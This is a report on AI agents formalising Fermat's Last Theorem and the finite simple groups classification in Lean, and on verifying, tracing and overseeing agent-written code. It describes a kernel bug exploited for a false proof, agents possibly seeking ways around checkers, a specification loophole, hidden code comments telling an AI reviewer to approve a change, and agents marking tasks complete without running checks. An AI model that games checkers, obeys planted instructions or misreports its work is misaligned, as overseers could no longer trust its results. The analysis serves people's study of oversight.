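The Lean statement can also be correct but differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 theorems, out of 290 with code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

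### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced a complete Lean version that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long. One person reading 400 lines an hour for eight hours a week would need about 78 years to finish it.

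Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally suggested what to work on next. The agents wrote the thousands of intermediate statements and usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement because it had argued through a case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample. These reviews spared the agents wasted work, but the final theorem didn't depend on them, because Lean's kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement.

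The agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, so Anthropic then checked the whole proof:

1. It recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. It built them as a single project, set to fail if the final theorem used anything beyond the three standard axioms or if the proof had a gap.
3. It ran the comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, which confirmed that the agents had proved the statement in a short reference file.
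4. It ran the proof through nanoda, a second kernel that a different programmer had written.

Buzzard also compiled the proof. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The final statement involves only whole numbers and powers, so anyone who knows school algebra can check it. The proof defines far more advanced objects, but the statement doesn't mention them, so a mistake in one of their definitions can't weaken the theorem.

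In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them. The new proof is one-seventh as long as the first. The task was easier this time because Anthropic gave the agents 59 intermediate statements to aim for, the definitions those statements use, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in the first run.

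The mathematics company Axiom Math used agents on a longer proof, which shows that mathematicians' list of the finite simple groups is complete. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the simple groups are the ones that cannot be broken down further. The original proof took mathematicians decades and fills about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by the company's staff put the proof into Lean in 24 days.

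Their work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, along with many small errors. The most serious problem concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) explains that the Lean proof takes a different route there.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
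|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Project's own definitions behind the final statement | None | None | About 5,600 lines |

The classification is harder to trust than Fermat's theorem because of the last row. Its statement depends on definitions of all the groups on the list, including 26 "sporadic" groups that belong to no family. Experts have checked Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, but most of these definitions aren't in it. At 400 lines an hour, someone could read all 5,600 lines in 14 hours, though understanding them would take an expert much longer. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

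He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could exist. But the proof wouldn't rule out a definition so loose that it also covered groups that don't belong on the list. The theorem would still be provable, as with the faulty definition of a prime.

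### Can an agent fool the checker?

The list of axioms matters because a proof can look finished while relying on something untrustworthy. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one unusual input, its logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program gave the whole text. Together these imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a few nonsensical lines as a proof of the theorem. Anyone who asked Lean for the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth one, added because the proof relied on compiled code.

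Bugs in the kernel are more serious, because the axiom list doesn't reveal them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that the kernel accepted because of a bug. Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even when using the comparator. According to the official account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report. In September Lean (2026) fixed three more kernel bugs found by AI testing.

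A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. Triggering the July bug required sending the kernel a specially built declaration that Lean's ordinary checks would have rejected. The risk is greater with agents, because one under pressure to finish a proof might look for a way around the checker. Using a second kernel still helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a different bug in each.

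An agent can also satisfy a request in an unintended way even when there is no bug. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* describes a challenge that asks the solver to fill in a definition stating whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The solver could define the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then correctly prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever solvers fill in definitions.

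### Proving that software is correct

The same method works for programs. The statement to prove is a specification, which sets out what the software must do separately from the code that does it. For decades, writing such proofs took too much work for most software. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, according to a programmer's blog post, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026).

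The blogger then tried it with AI on a program that unpacks compressed files. The specification for the part that builds a table has four conditions, including one on the table's size and one that every step leads to a valid entry. Several language models could prove that the code met all four in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier. The proof covers only the table, and the blogger warns that the effort may grow too fast in larger systems.

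A team of ten agents went further with lean-zip, a compression library. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger removed the theorems so that Claude wouldn't know someone had verified the library, then had Claude attack it. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory errors in the library's own code.

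It did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the software that runs Lean programs, which every Lean proof about a program assumes is correct. The other was in the part of the library that reads archive files, which the agents had proved nothing about. If a 156-byte file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the program would crash trying to reserve that much space.

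The theorem about compression would also be true of a library that left every file unchanged, since decompressing would still return the original. The lean-zip agents proved other properties too, but a reader who saw only this theorem might believe it guaranteed more than it does. Similarly, an agent could prove that the insurance function always divides by 365 correctly, and customers would still pay the wrong amount in leap years.

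Suppose the online shop wants a proof that its checkout never charges anyone twice. A checkout that never charges anyone meets that specification, so the shop must also require that a successful order is paid for. The proof then needs an assumption about the payment service, because another company runs it. If someone writes "the service never charges the same reference number twice", Lean will accept the proof for a checkout that retries for 90 seconds. But the real service keeps the number for only 60 seconds, so some customers would pay twice.

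If the assumption includes the 60-second limit, however, the proof for a 90-second checkout will fail. The agents in the earlier example left the reason for the 50-second limit out of the diff. When that reason is part of the specification, a later agent can't overlook it, as it could a comment in the code. But someone has to know about the 60-second limit and put it in the specification, and a reviewer has to notice if it's missing.

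Most teams use cheaper checks. A test runs the program on chosen inputs, and a scenario describes what a user is trying to do and what should happen. All three kinds of check can miss the same fault:

| Check | What a pass means | How a checkout that charges twice could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof against a specification | The requirement holds for every input, if the assumptions are true | The specification assumes the service never forgets a reference number |
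| Test | The program gave the expected result for the chosen inputs | No test includes a retry after 60 seconds |
| Scenario | A simulated customer got what they wanted | The simulated payment service never forgets a reference number |

### StrongDM's rule against reviewing code

StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to companies' servers and databases, relies completely on scenarios. Its AI team's rules include "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration of the team's work, described it as an example of the "Dark Factory" level of AI adoption, where nobody looks at the code.

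People at StrongDM decide what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. Agents then write the code, run it through the scenarios and revise it until the results are good enough. The scenarios run against working copies of other companies' services, including the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. StrongDM calls these copies its Digital Twin Universe. According to Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), the team runs thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies, without the real services' usage limits and fees, and asks how often real users would get what they need.

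That question suits software that doesn't have one right answer for every input, but a high success rate can hide a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects one checkout in 10,000. If 3,000 scenarios were a random sample of real purchases, there would be about a 74% chance that none showed it. With 30,000, the chance would fall to 5%. But if the fault occurs only when the payment service loses a reference number, and the copy used in the scenarios never loses one, more runs won't reveal it.

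Outside critics have focused on this dependence on AI at every stage. Aktagon calls it circular because the same technology writes and judges the code, so both steps may share blind spots. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the copy it was tested against. The objection about tests may be overstated, because StrongDM says that people define the scenarios. If so, people still choose what to check, even if agents write the tests from their descriptions.

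The copies seem to be the weaker part. An agent that misunderstands Okta could make the same mistake in the product and in the copy of Okta, and every scenario would pass. StrongDM could look for such mistakes by regularly sending the same requests to both the copy and the real service and comparing the answers. That would give people a small set of differences to examine without reading the code. There seems to be no outside audit of StrongDM's code, so the number of faults its method misses is unknown.

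### Correct work that nobody understands

None of these checks measures whether a person could understand the result or change it safely. About two weeks after the first Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare its proof with the one that Buzzard's project at Imperial College London is writing for people to read and reuse. Claude's answer was unflattering:

- Anthropic removed the agents' notes before publishing the proof, because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.
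- Around 40% of the theorems stated in the proof files are exact copies of ones stated elsewhere in the project.
- One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.
- Moving to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib meant changing 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.

The proof also covers several famous theorems only in the special cases it uses, and its documentation warns readers not to cite it for the general versions.

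This matters less for a finished theorem than for software, because Fermat's Last Theorem won't change and few people need to read a proof once Lean has accepted it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But he told Anthropic that proofs like this are now robust enough to build on, and the second run reused 47 of the lemmas.

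A specification can become outdated when people change what they want the software to do. If the online shop decides to accept payment in instalments, "never charge a customer twice for one order" becomes the wrong rule. The old proof is still valid, but only for the old rule. Someone has to work out which parts of the code depend on that rule, and if agents wrote all of those parts, the specification may be the only part of the program that anyone at the shop has read.

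## Who made a change, and who answers for it?

If a fault turns up in code that nobody at a company has read, investigators depend on the records the agents and reviewers left. They need provenance, the record of who or what made a change, from which instructions and by which steps. They also need to know who is accountable, meaning which person or organisation must explain the change and bear the consequences. Even a complete record of what ten agents did doesn't settle accountability, because it may not show which person should have stopped them.

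### What each record shows

Every commit in a change stores the state of the files, a link to the previous commit, a date, a message and an author's name. The version control system Git takes the name from a setting that anyone can edit, so an author line is a claim, not proof. Other records can accompany it:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Author line | The name that a person or program entered | Whether the name is right |
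| Co-author or "Assisted-by" line | Someone declared a second contributor or the use of AI | How much each contributed |
| "Signed-off-by" line | Someone certified their right to submit the code | Whether they understood it |
| Cryptographic signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this commit | Whether a person or an agent wrote it |
| Stored agent session | The instructions, the agent's replies and its actions | Whether anyone checked the result |

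Agent products fill in these records differently. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's Copilot agent lists itself as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. It also signs the commit and links to a log of the session. Claude Code lists the person as the author and, by default, adds the model as co-author, though users can turn this off. Cursor's cloud agents sign their commits, so GitHub can confirm that Cursor produced them, but Cursor's documentation doesn't specify whether the author line names the person or the agent.

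A missing AI label is also ambiguous, because the author may have used no AI or may have used it without saying so. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* therefore treats unlabelled code as "unknown" and lets authors who used no AI add the label "none". The other labels distinguish code that AI edited, code that AI wrote with human prompting and review, and code that AI wrote without oversight.

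Of these records, only a stored session is likely to contain the reasons for a change. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes a product from the company Entire that saves the prompts, the transcript and the agent's actions on a separate branch of the codebase. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 announcements, policies and essays about the future of pull requests, and 22 of them named lost provenance as a problem. None of the 22 tested whether session records help reviewers find defects.

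### Proving where a release came from

Software suppliers already have tools for proving where a program came from. With in-toto, a project lists the steps between source code and release and who may perform each one. Each step then produces a signed record of its input and output files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets increasingly strict requirements for such records. Sigstore lets people and build systems sign files with an existing identity, such as an email account.

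If the online shop used all three, it could prove that its build system had made a release from a particular commit and that nobody had altered the files on the way. This would help stop an attacker from swapping in a different program. But the shop could prove the same things about a release made from a commit that nobody had read. Farrag and Saber point out that these tools establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, not that a person reviewed the change. The shop could make approval one of the signed steps, but the signature would prove only that someone had used a colleague's account to approve the change.

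### Tracing one change

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent team to reduce failed payments. The planner gives out three tasks. Worker A raises the retry limit from 50 to 90 seconds, worker B rewrites the message that customers see while they wait, and worker C updates a test that still expects 50 seconds. All three commit through the same agent account. The product signs the commits and adds the developer as co-author. A colleague approves the pull request without comment, and the developer merges it.

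The payment service still forgets a reference number after 60 seconds, so the longer limit can charge a customer twice. Seven months later, someone complains, and the shop tries to find out what happened:

| Question | Where the answer would be | Can the shop still find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which change raised the limit, and when? | Commit | Yes |
| Which product wrote it? | Author line and signature | Yes |
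| Who asked for the work? | Co-author line | Yes, unless someone had turned the line off |
| Which worker raised the limit? | Agent sessions | Only if the shop kept them |
| Why did the planner want 90 seconds? | Planner's session | Only if the shop kept it |
| Who approved the change? | Pull request | Usually |
| Which releases contained it? | Signed build records | If the shop made them |
| Did the colleague read the code? | Nowhere | No |
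| Did any agent know about the 60-second limit? | A handoff note from the earlier project | Only if the shop kept it and knows where to look |

Farrag and Saber are more pessimistic about approvals. They conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who had endorsed a change, because GitHub's audit log keeps review entries for 180 days and doesn't distinguish approvals from reviews that only comment. That seems right for the audit log but too strong for the pull request, whose page normally still shows who approved it. Researchers such as Yu and colleagues count approvals from these public reviews.

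The question in the last row of the table is the hardest to answer, even with complete logs, because the note about the 60-second limit belongs to a different project and no new commit refers to it. Losing the design rationale during the first project therefore makes the second one harder to investigate too.

### What agents' logs contain

Keeping every session would answer more of these questions, but it also creates problems. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 sessions that one of them had run with GitHub's Copilot agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each lasting from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

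An episode counted as unverified if the agent ran no check after its last edit. Running the changed program, compiling it or opening a page in a browser all counted as checks, and formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that agents ran. A program labelled 25.1% of the episodes unverified. One of the researchers then inspected 30 episodes with each label. Of the "unverified" labels, 83.3% were right, and of the "verified" labels, 3.3% were wrong. Correcting for both kinds of error gives

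0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

or 23.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent also marked 322 items on its to-do lists as completed after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), it had run no check between the edit and marking the item completed.

These figures come from one developer using one product, so they are not an estimate for agents in general, let alone for agent teams. They could also be too high or too low for this developer, because the program couldn't detect testing the developer did by hand and counted a check as verification even if it failed.

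The logs also contained secrets. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Some may be false matches, but 208 were very likely real tokens, with five different tokens among them. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were human prompts. The rest were the agent's messages and the commands it ran, so one secret can end up in a log many times. A team that publishes its sessions alongside its code could expose its passwords.

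Soei, the system that Khan and Kumar K S propose, avoids this by recording events without their content. An entry might show that an agent edited a certain file and then ran a test, but not the prompt, the code or the agent's reasoning. To make tampering visible, the system gives each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values together. If someone later alters one entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The researchers altered an entry and their program detected the change. But someone who controls the whole record could recompute all the later hashes, so a careful team would keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The record was a fifth the size of the original logs and contained none of the secrets.

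At the online shop, a record like this would show which worker changed the retry limit and whether any check ran afterwards. It wouldn't show why the planner chose 90 seconds, because the system leaves out prompts and reasoning to avoid storing secrets. A team that wants the reasons has to store some of that text with the secrets removed, or have someone write the reasons down separately.

The shop would also need a way to connect the change to the earlier project. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one read a file that the other had last changed. A rule that linked sessions when one started within ten minutes of the other's end found only six of these pairs, because the median gap between writing a file and reading it in another session was 8.8 days. If the shop searched by file, it would be able to trace the new retry limit back to the session that set the old one.

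### Who the contracts hold responsible

The companies that sell coding agents mostly place accountability on their customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analysed 14 contracts and policies covering nine AI coding tools, as of February 2026. Under these terms, customers generally own what the tools produce and are responsible for checking that it is correct and legal.

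Cursor and Replit require customers to cover certain losses that the companies suffer because of how customers use their products. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against legal claims over its models' output, but not if the customer turned off or ignored the relevant safety features.

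Treude mainly criticizes the contracts for treating delegation to an agent as ordinary use of a tool. Under them, a customer whose agent works alone for a day is as responsible for the result as one who accepts a single suggested line. He considers this reasonable when a person supervises closely, but less so when agents plan and carry out long series of changes. He suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting the work, approving the plan, making the change and merging it. In the online shop example, the developer would answer for the request, and whoever approved the plan would answer for the 90-second limit. Nobody approved the plan, and this scheme would have shown that before the merge.

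Farrag and Saber compared the contracts with what the products do. They collected 121 items, 107 of them distinct. These included the documentation for Copilot's agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, as well as 18 policy documents from seven companies. For each of nine steps, from assigning a task to releasing the code, they noted who may act, who has to check the work, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

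Farrag and Saber's clearest example is Cursor. Its terms make the customer responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it, but Cursor also sells a feature that rates the risk of a pull request and approves it if the risk is below a limit the customer has set. Farrag and Saber accept that this needn't be a legal contradiction, since a customer can delegate the evaluation and still answer for it. They worry that the approval looks the same whether a person or the agent made the judgment. GitHub's audit log can mark an action as an agent's, but it isn't clear from the documentation that it would mark these approvals that way, because Cursor's feature can act through a user's account or a shared one.

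Two weeks after the documents were collected, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's reviews count as approvals. Both companies leave the feature off unless a customer turns it on.

Even controls that require a person to act may not require that person to read anything. By default, GitHub won't run a project's automated workflows on a Copilot agent's pull request until someone with permission clicks a button. GitHub's guidance tells that person to review the code first, but the button works even if they haven't. Farrag and Saber counted 15 controls that block work until a check happens, and customers can switch off, bypass or choose not to enable 13 of them.

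Farrag and Saber's broadest finding is that no document they collected describes a record showing that the customer had performed the required check. This finding deserves some caution, because it is hard to prove that something is absent from a hundred documents. They had also made eight narrower claims that the documentation didn't mention something, and other readers who searched for counterexamples refuted five of them. For example, the first reading found no rule in Claude Code's documentation against merging unreviewed work, but a second reader found a page explaining that, in one mode, the product blocks an agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

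The broad finding held up across repeated readings of the main pages, but Farrag and Saber themselves advise readers to weigh it against that record. A simpler reason to find it plausible is that reading leaves no trace. A company could record that a reviewer had ticked a box, but it couldn't record that they had done the check properly without testing their understanding.

GitHub's terms for individuals require users to review, test and validate output, but the three documents for business customers that Farrag and Saber examined contain no such duty. Business customers may still have this duty under general law or under Microsoft's product terms, which GitHub's documents refer to but Farrag and Saber did not collect.

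### When blame falls on the nearest person

A contract that holds the customer responsible doesn't settle which employee takes the blame. Farrag and Saber apply the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it.

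The colleague who approved the 90-second limit could end up in this position. The agents had chosen the limit, changed the test to match it and left the 60-second rule out of the pull request. But the colleague's name is on the approval, so an investigation that looks only at the pull request would probably go no further than the colleague. It would also miss a decision by managers to let the volume of changes grow beyond what reviewers could read.

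Farrag and Saber's documents show how this could happen, but they aren't evidence that it does. The contracts divide responsibility between the company selling the agent and its customer, usually another company, and have no rule for blaming an individual. And few respondents to the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported held the approver accountable.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules might seem to require a person to oversee coding agents.

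These duties apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and Farrag and Saber found nothing in the classification that covers coding agents. On their reading, the Act doesn't require the online shop to have anyone read its agents' code.

The software that agents write, however, could be high-risk, as a system for ranking job applicants might be. Article 14 would then require that people be able to oversee how the system ranks applicants, but not that a person review each change to its code. Article 12 would require the system to record events automatically while it runs, but nobody could tell from a log of rankings why an agent had written the ranking code in a certain way.

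### How open-source projects assign responsibility

Open-source projects can't rely on employment contracts or managers to hold contributors to account, so many have started writing rules on AI use. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added 36 policies from well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281.

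| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Require close human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| State that the human contributor is accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbid AI in code contributions | 14.9% |

Popular projects therefore seldom ban AI outright, though the researchers found no policy for about seven in eight of the 2,000 projects. The rules are new and still changing. Of 92 policy files that deal only with AI, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers have already revised about half of the 92.

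The projects disagree on what contributors should disclose. Some ask contributors to describe how they used AI, others to name the tool, and a few to say how much of the work it did. Some require an "Assisted-by" line, while others forbid the co-author line that some agents add automatically. An agent team that contributes to several projects would have to follow different rules in each.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has some of the clearest rules on responsibility. Its guide *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a human can legally certify the right to submit code. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rules grew out of a 2025 maintainers'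 meeting, where the developer Sasha Levin promised to write down what the maintainers had agreed but didn't commit to enforcing it.

The first version of these rules also asked contributors to name the AI tool and model. In July 2026, Brauner replaced the names with the general label "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026). He argued that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. The Linux kernel's *coding assistants* now uses the general label. Reviewers can still see that AI was involved, but if one model kept making the same mistake, maintainers couldn't use the label to find its other contributions.

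If applied strictly, the duty to review everything would also limit the size of agent teams' contributions. Nobody could have reviewed the million lines of code in Cursor's browser within a week.

Other projects restrict who may contribute. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has repeatedly tightened its rules. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, began requiring contributors to disclose AI use in August 2025, and by late January 2026 he allowed AI-generated changes only from maintainers or for issues the project had already accepted. Treude and Baltes report that Ghostty now automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. The browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers.

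These restrictions protect reviewers' time, but they also exclude people who would have done careful work. Maintainers have little evidence for telling the two groups apart. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at why maintainers had closed pull requests that they marked as low-quality AI work. In most cases they left no comment or review, and in some others the only reason they gave was that the change looked AI-generated. The contributor then can't tell why the project refused the change, and the project still doesn't know how the contributor made it.

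The compiler project LLVM has a more specific test for whether a contribution deserves attention. The proposal for its *LLVM AI tool policy* quotes the writer Nadia Eghbal, who calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. A very large change can be extractive even if its code is good.

### A 13,000-line change to OCaml

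In November 2025, the maintainers of the programming language OCaml refused a 13,000-line AI-generated change from Joel Reymont, who wanted better tools for debugging OCaml programs on a Mac. According to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, the maintainers were concerned about copyright and how the change fitted the project's practices, and they lacked the people to review it. At 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed more than 32 hours to read it once.

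In *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, a discussion on the OCaml forum, Reymont explained that Claude had written most of the code over several days while OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, and that Codex had written roughly the last tenth. He hadn't written any of the code himself, but he said he could follow the implementation and people should bring any problems to him. By the standards of most policies that Hora and colleagues collected, he had disclosed his use of AI and accepted responsibility.

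He couldn't explain everything in the code, though, so a person's promise to answer for a change doesn't guarantee that they can explain it. A note by the programmer joshua stein (2025) quotes his answer about one of the AI's choices: "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

Another participant in the discussion also thought that the code largely copied work from OxCaml, a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street. Reymont replied that he had asked an AI to compare the two and it had found substantial differences. That didn't settle the matter, because a maintainer who doubted the AI-written code had no particular reason to trust an AI's comparison. A complete record of the sessions might have shown whether the agents had consulted OxCaml's code, but not whether a model had learned it during training.

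The same participant said people were already working on bringing these features to OCaml, and that this would take time because the change was large and detailed. Reymont had found it most efficient to let the AI build the whole thing first, but the projects he approached wanted to discuss the design first. He decided to work on his own projects instead.

OCaml has since written down its expectations without banning AI. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a forum thread that JF started in 2026, a participant quoted a rule against "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand". The participant was less sure what to do about good work by people who had used AI and taken ownership of the result. They also didn't want to train themselves to recognise AI-generated code, because policing contributors that way would make reviewers miserable.

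### Proposals for replacing pull requests

Some developers think the pull request no longer fits work done by AI agents. Treude and Baltes distinguish five jobs it does. It groups changes for merging, lets people review them, records the reasons for them, shows who proposed and approved them, and lets outsiders contribute. Of the documents they reviewed, 44 took a position on its future. Most favored keeping pull requests in some form, with additional tools or with limits on who may open them, and 11 favored replacing them.

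| Proposal | How it would work | Documents describing it |
|---|---|---|
| Review by risk | Tools direct reviewers to the riskiest parts of a change | 14 |
| Restriction | Only certain people may submit changes | 13 |
| Stored sessions | The project keeps the agent's session with the code | 9 |
| Threads | People discuss, revise and merge a change inside a conversation with an agent | 8 |
| Prompt requests | People review the instructions for an agent, in some versions instead of the code | 6 |

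The numbers measure what people write about, not what most projects do, and 22 of the 50 documents came from companies selling related products. Projects had put restriction into practice more often than any other response. No measurement in the documents tested whether any of these proposals improves review. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment in which developers will review agents' changes with the code alone, with the prompt, with a short summary of the reasons, or with the full session.

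Only one company, the code editor maker Zed, reported using a replacement for pull requests. Its tool, Delta, uses threads in which a reviewer can ask the agent to explain or revise part of a change, and the comments stay attached as the code changes. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta itself this way. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor because it doesn't want to shut out existing contributors.

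Threads could preserve reasons that a pull request would lose, because the discussion happens where the agent does the work. But Zed hosts Delta's threads, whereas Entire's session records are in the project's own repository, so an investigator at the online shop would need access to Zed's service. Outside researchers who looked only at pull requests would wrongly conclude that nobody had reviewed the changes.

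Few of the proposals address accountability. Ten documents propose restricting contributions to people the project knows or trusts, and five propose giving agents their own identities and limited permissions. An agent's identity could have helped the shop find out which worker raised the retry limit, but a person would still have to answer for the double charge.

Prompt requests would shift responsibility to the project. Alejandro Revilla, founder of the payment software project jPOS, suggests that outsiders submit prompts, which maintainers would refine and run themselves. The maintainers would then know exactly which instructions and tools produced the code, without having to trust a stranger's account. But under the contracts that Treude analysed, they would also become the agent's users and be responsible for checking everything it wrote.

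## Does human oversight still work when most changes go unread?

Human oversight of software works if someone has the authority, time and understanding to stop a bad change, and sometimes does stop one. The colleague at the online shop who approved the 90-second retry limit had the authority to refuse it but didn't know about the payment service's 60-second rule, so the approval didn't protect customers. Actual rejections matter because a team that never rejects anything may have excellent agents or may have stopped looking.

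People disagree about how to keep oversight working as AI agents produce more code. Some want a person to approve every change, others want people to review only the risky ones, and still others want people to set goals and check results without reading the code.

### Approving every change

If a person has to approve every change, nobody needs to predict which ones are dangerous, and there is always someone who can refuse. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) explains how this can fail when changes arrive far faster than a reviewer can understand them. The reviewer still approves them, but relies on signals such as passing tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". It leaves a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has both the authority to approve a change and the capacity to understand it.

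Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day and needs 20 minutes to understand a change, so they can review 12 changes a day (H). Agents that open two pull requests an hour around the clock, as Cate's do, produce 48 a day (G). To review them all, the reviewer can spend only five minutes on each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that below some minimum time a person can't work out what a change does at all, so five minutes doesn't give a quarter of the understanding that 20 minutes would. They have no data on what that minimum is, but say their argument holds as long as there is one.

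They also argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse, because each passing test gives a busy reviewer another reason not to open the code. That may happen, but tests can also free time for harder questions. Some of the developers Newman and colleagues interviewed said the same of AI tools.

The reviewer in the example could instead study 12 changes properly and leave 36 unread. A rule that every change needs approval hides this choice, because the reviewer still approves the 36 unread ones.

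Romanchuk and Bondar think organisations must limit how many changes agents produce, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let automated systems release code while the organisation answers for the results. Limiting output gives up some of the agents' speed. Making someone responsible for a batch means accepting that some changes in it will be bad. The law on automated release is largely undeveloped.

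### Keeping people for the risky changes

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer because agents can find defects, enforce style, look for security holes and explain a change to anyone who asks. He considers having people review agent-written code a dead end, because reviewers approve plausible code when careful checking would take too long, and the review queue grows with the agents' output. Reviewing also takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and as agents improve, there are fewer faults that only a person would find.

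Despite his paper's title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code that a named person must be accountable for, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen.

He responds to several objections. An AI reviewer may approve something it doesn't understand, so he would require approval from several different agents and train them to report uncertainty. He would protect a system's overall design with design documents and separate architecture reviews, since reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on smaller matters. He has no complete answer to hidden instructions, such as a code comment telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. He also accepts that teams would lose some of the informal conversation through which people learn from each other.

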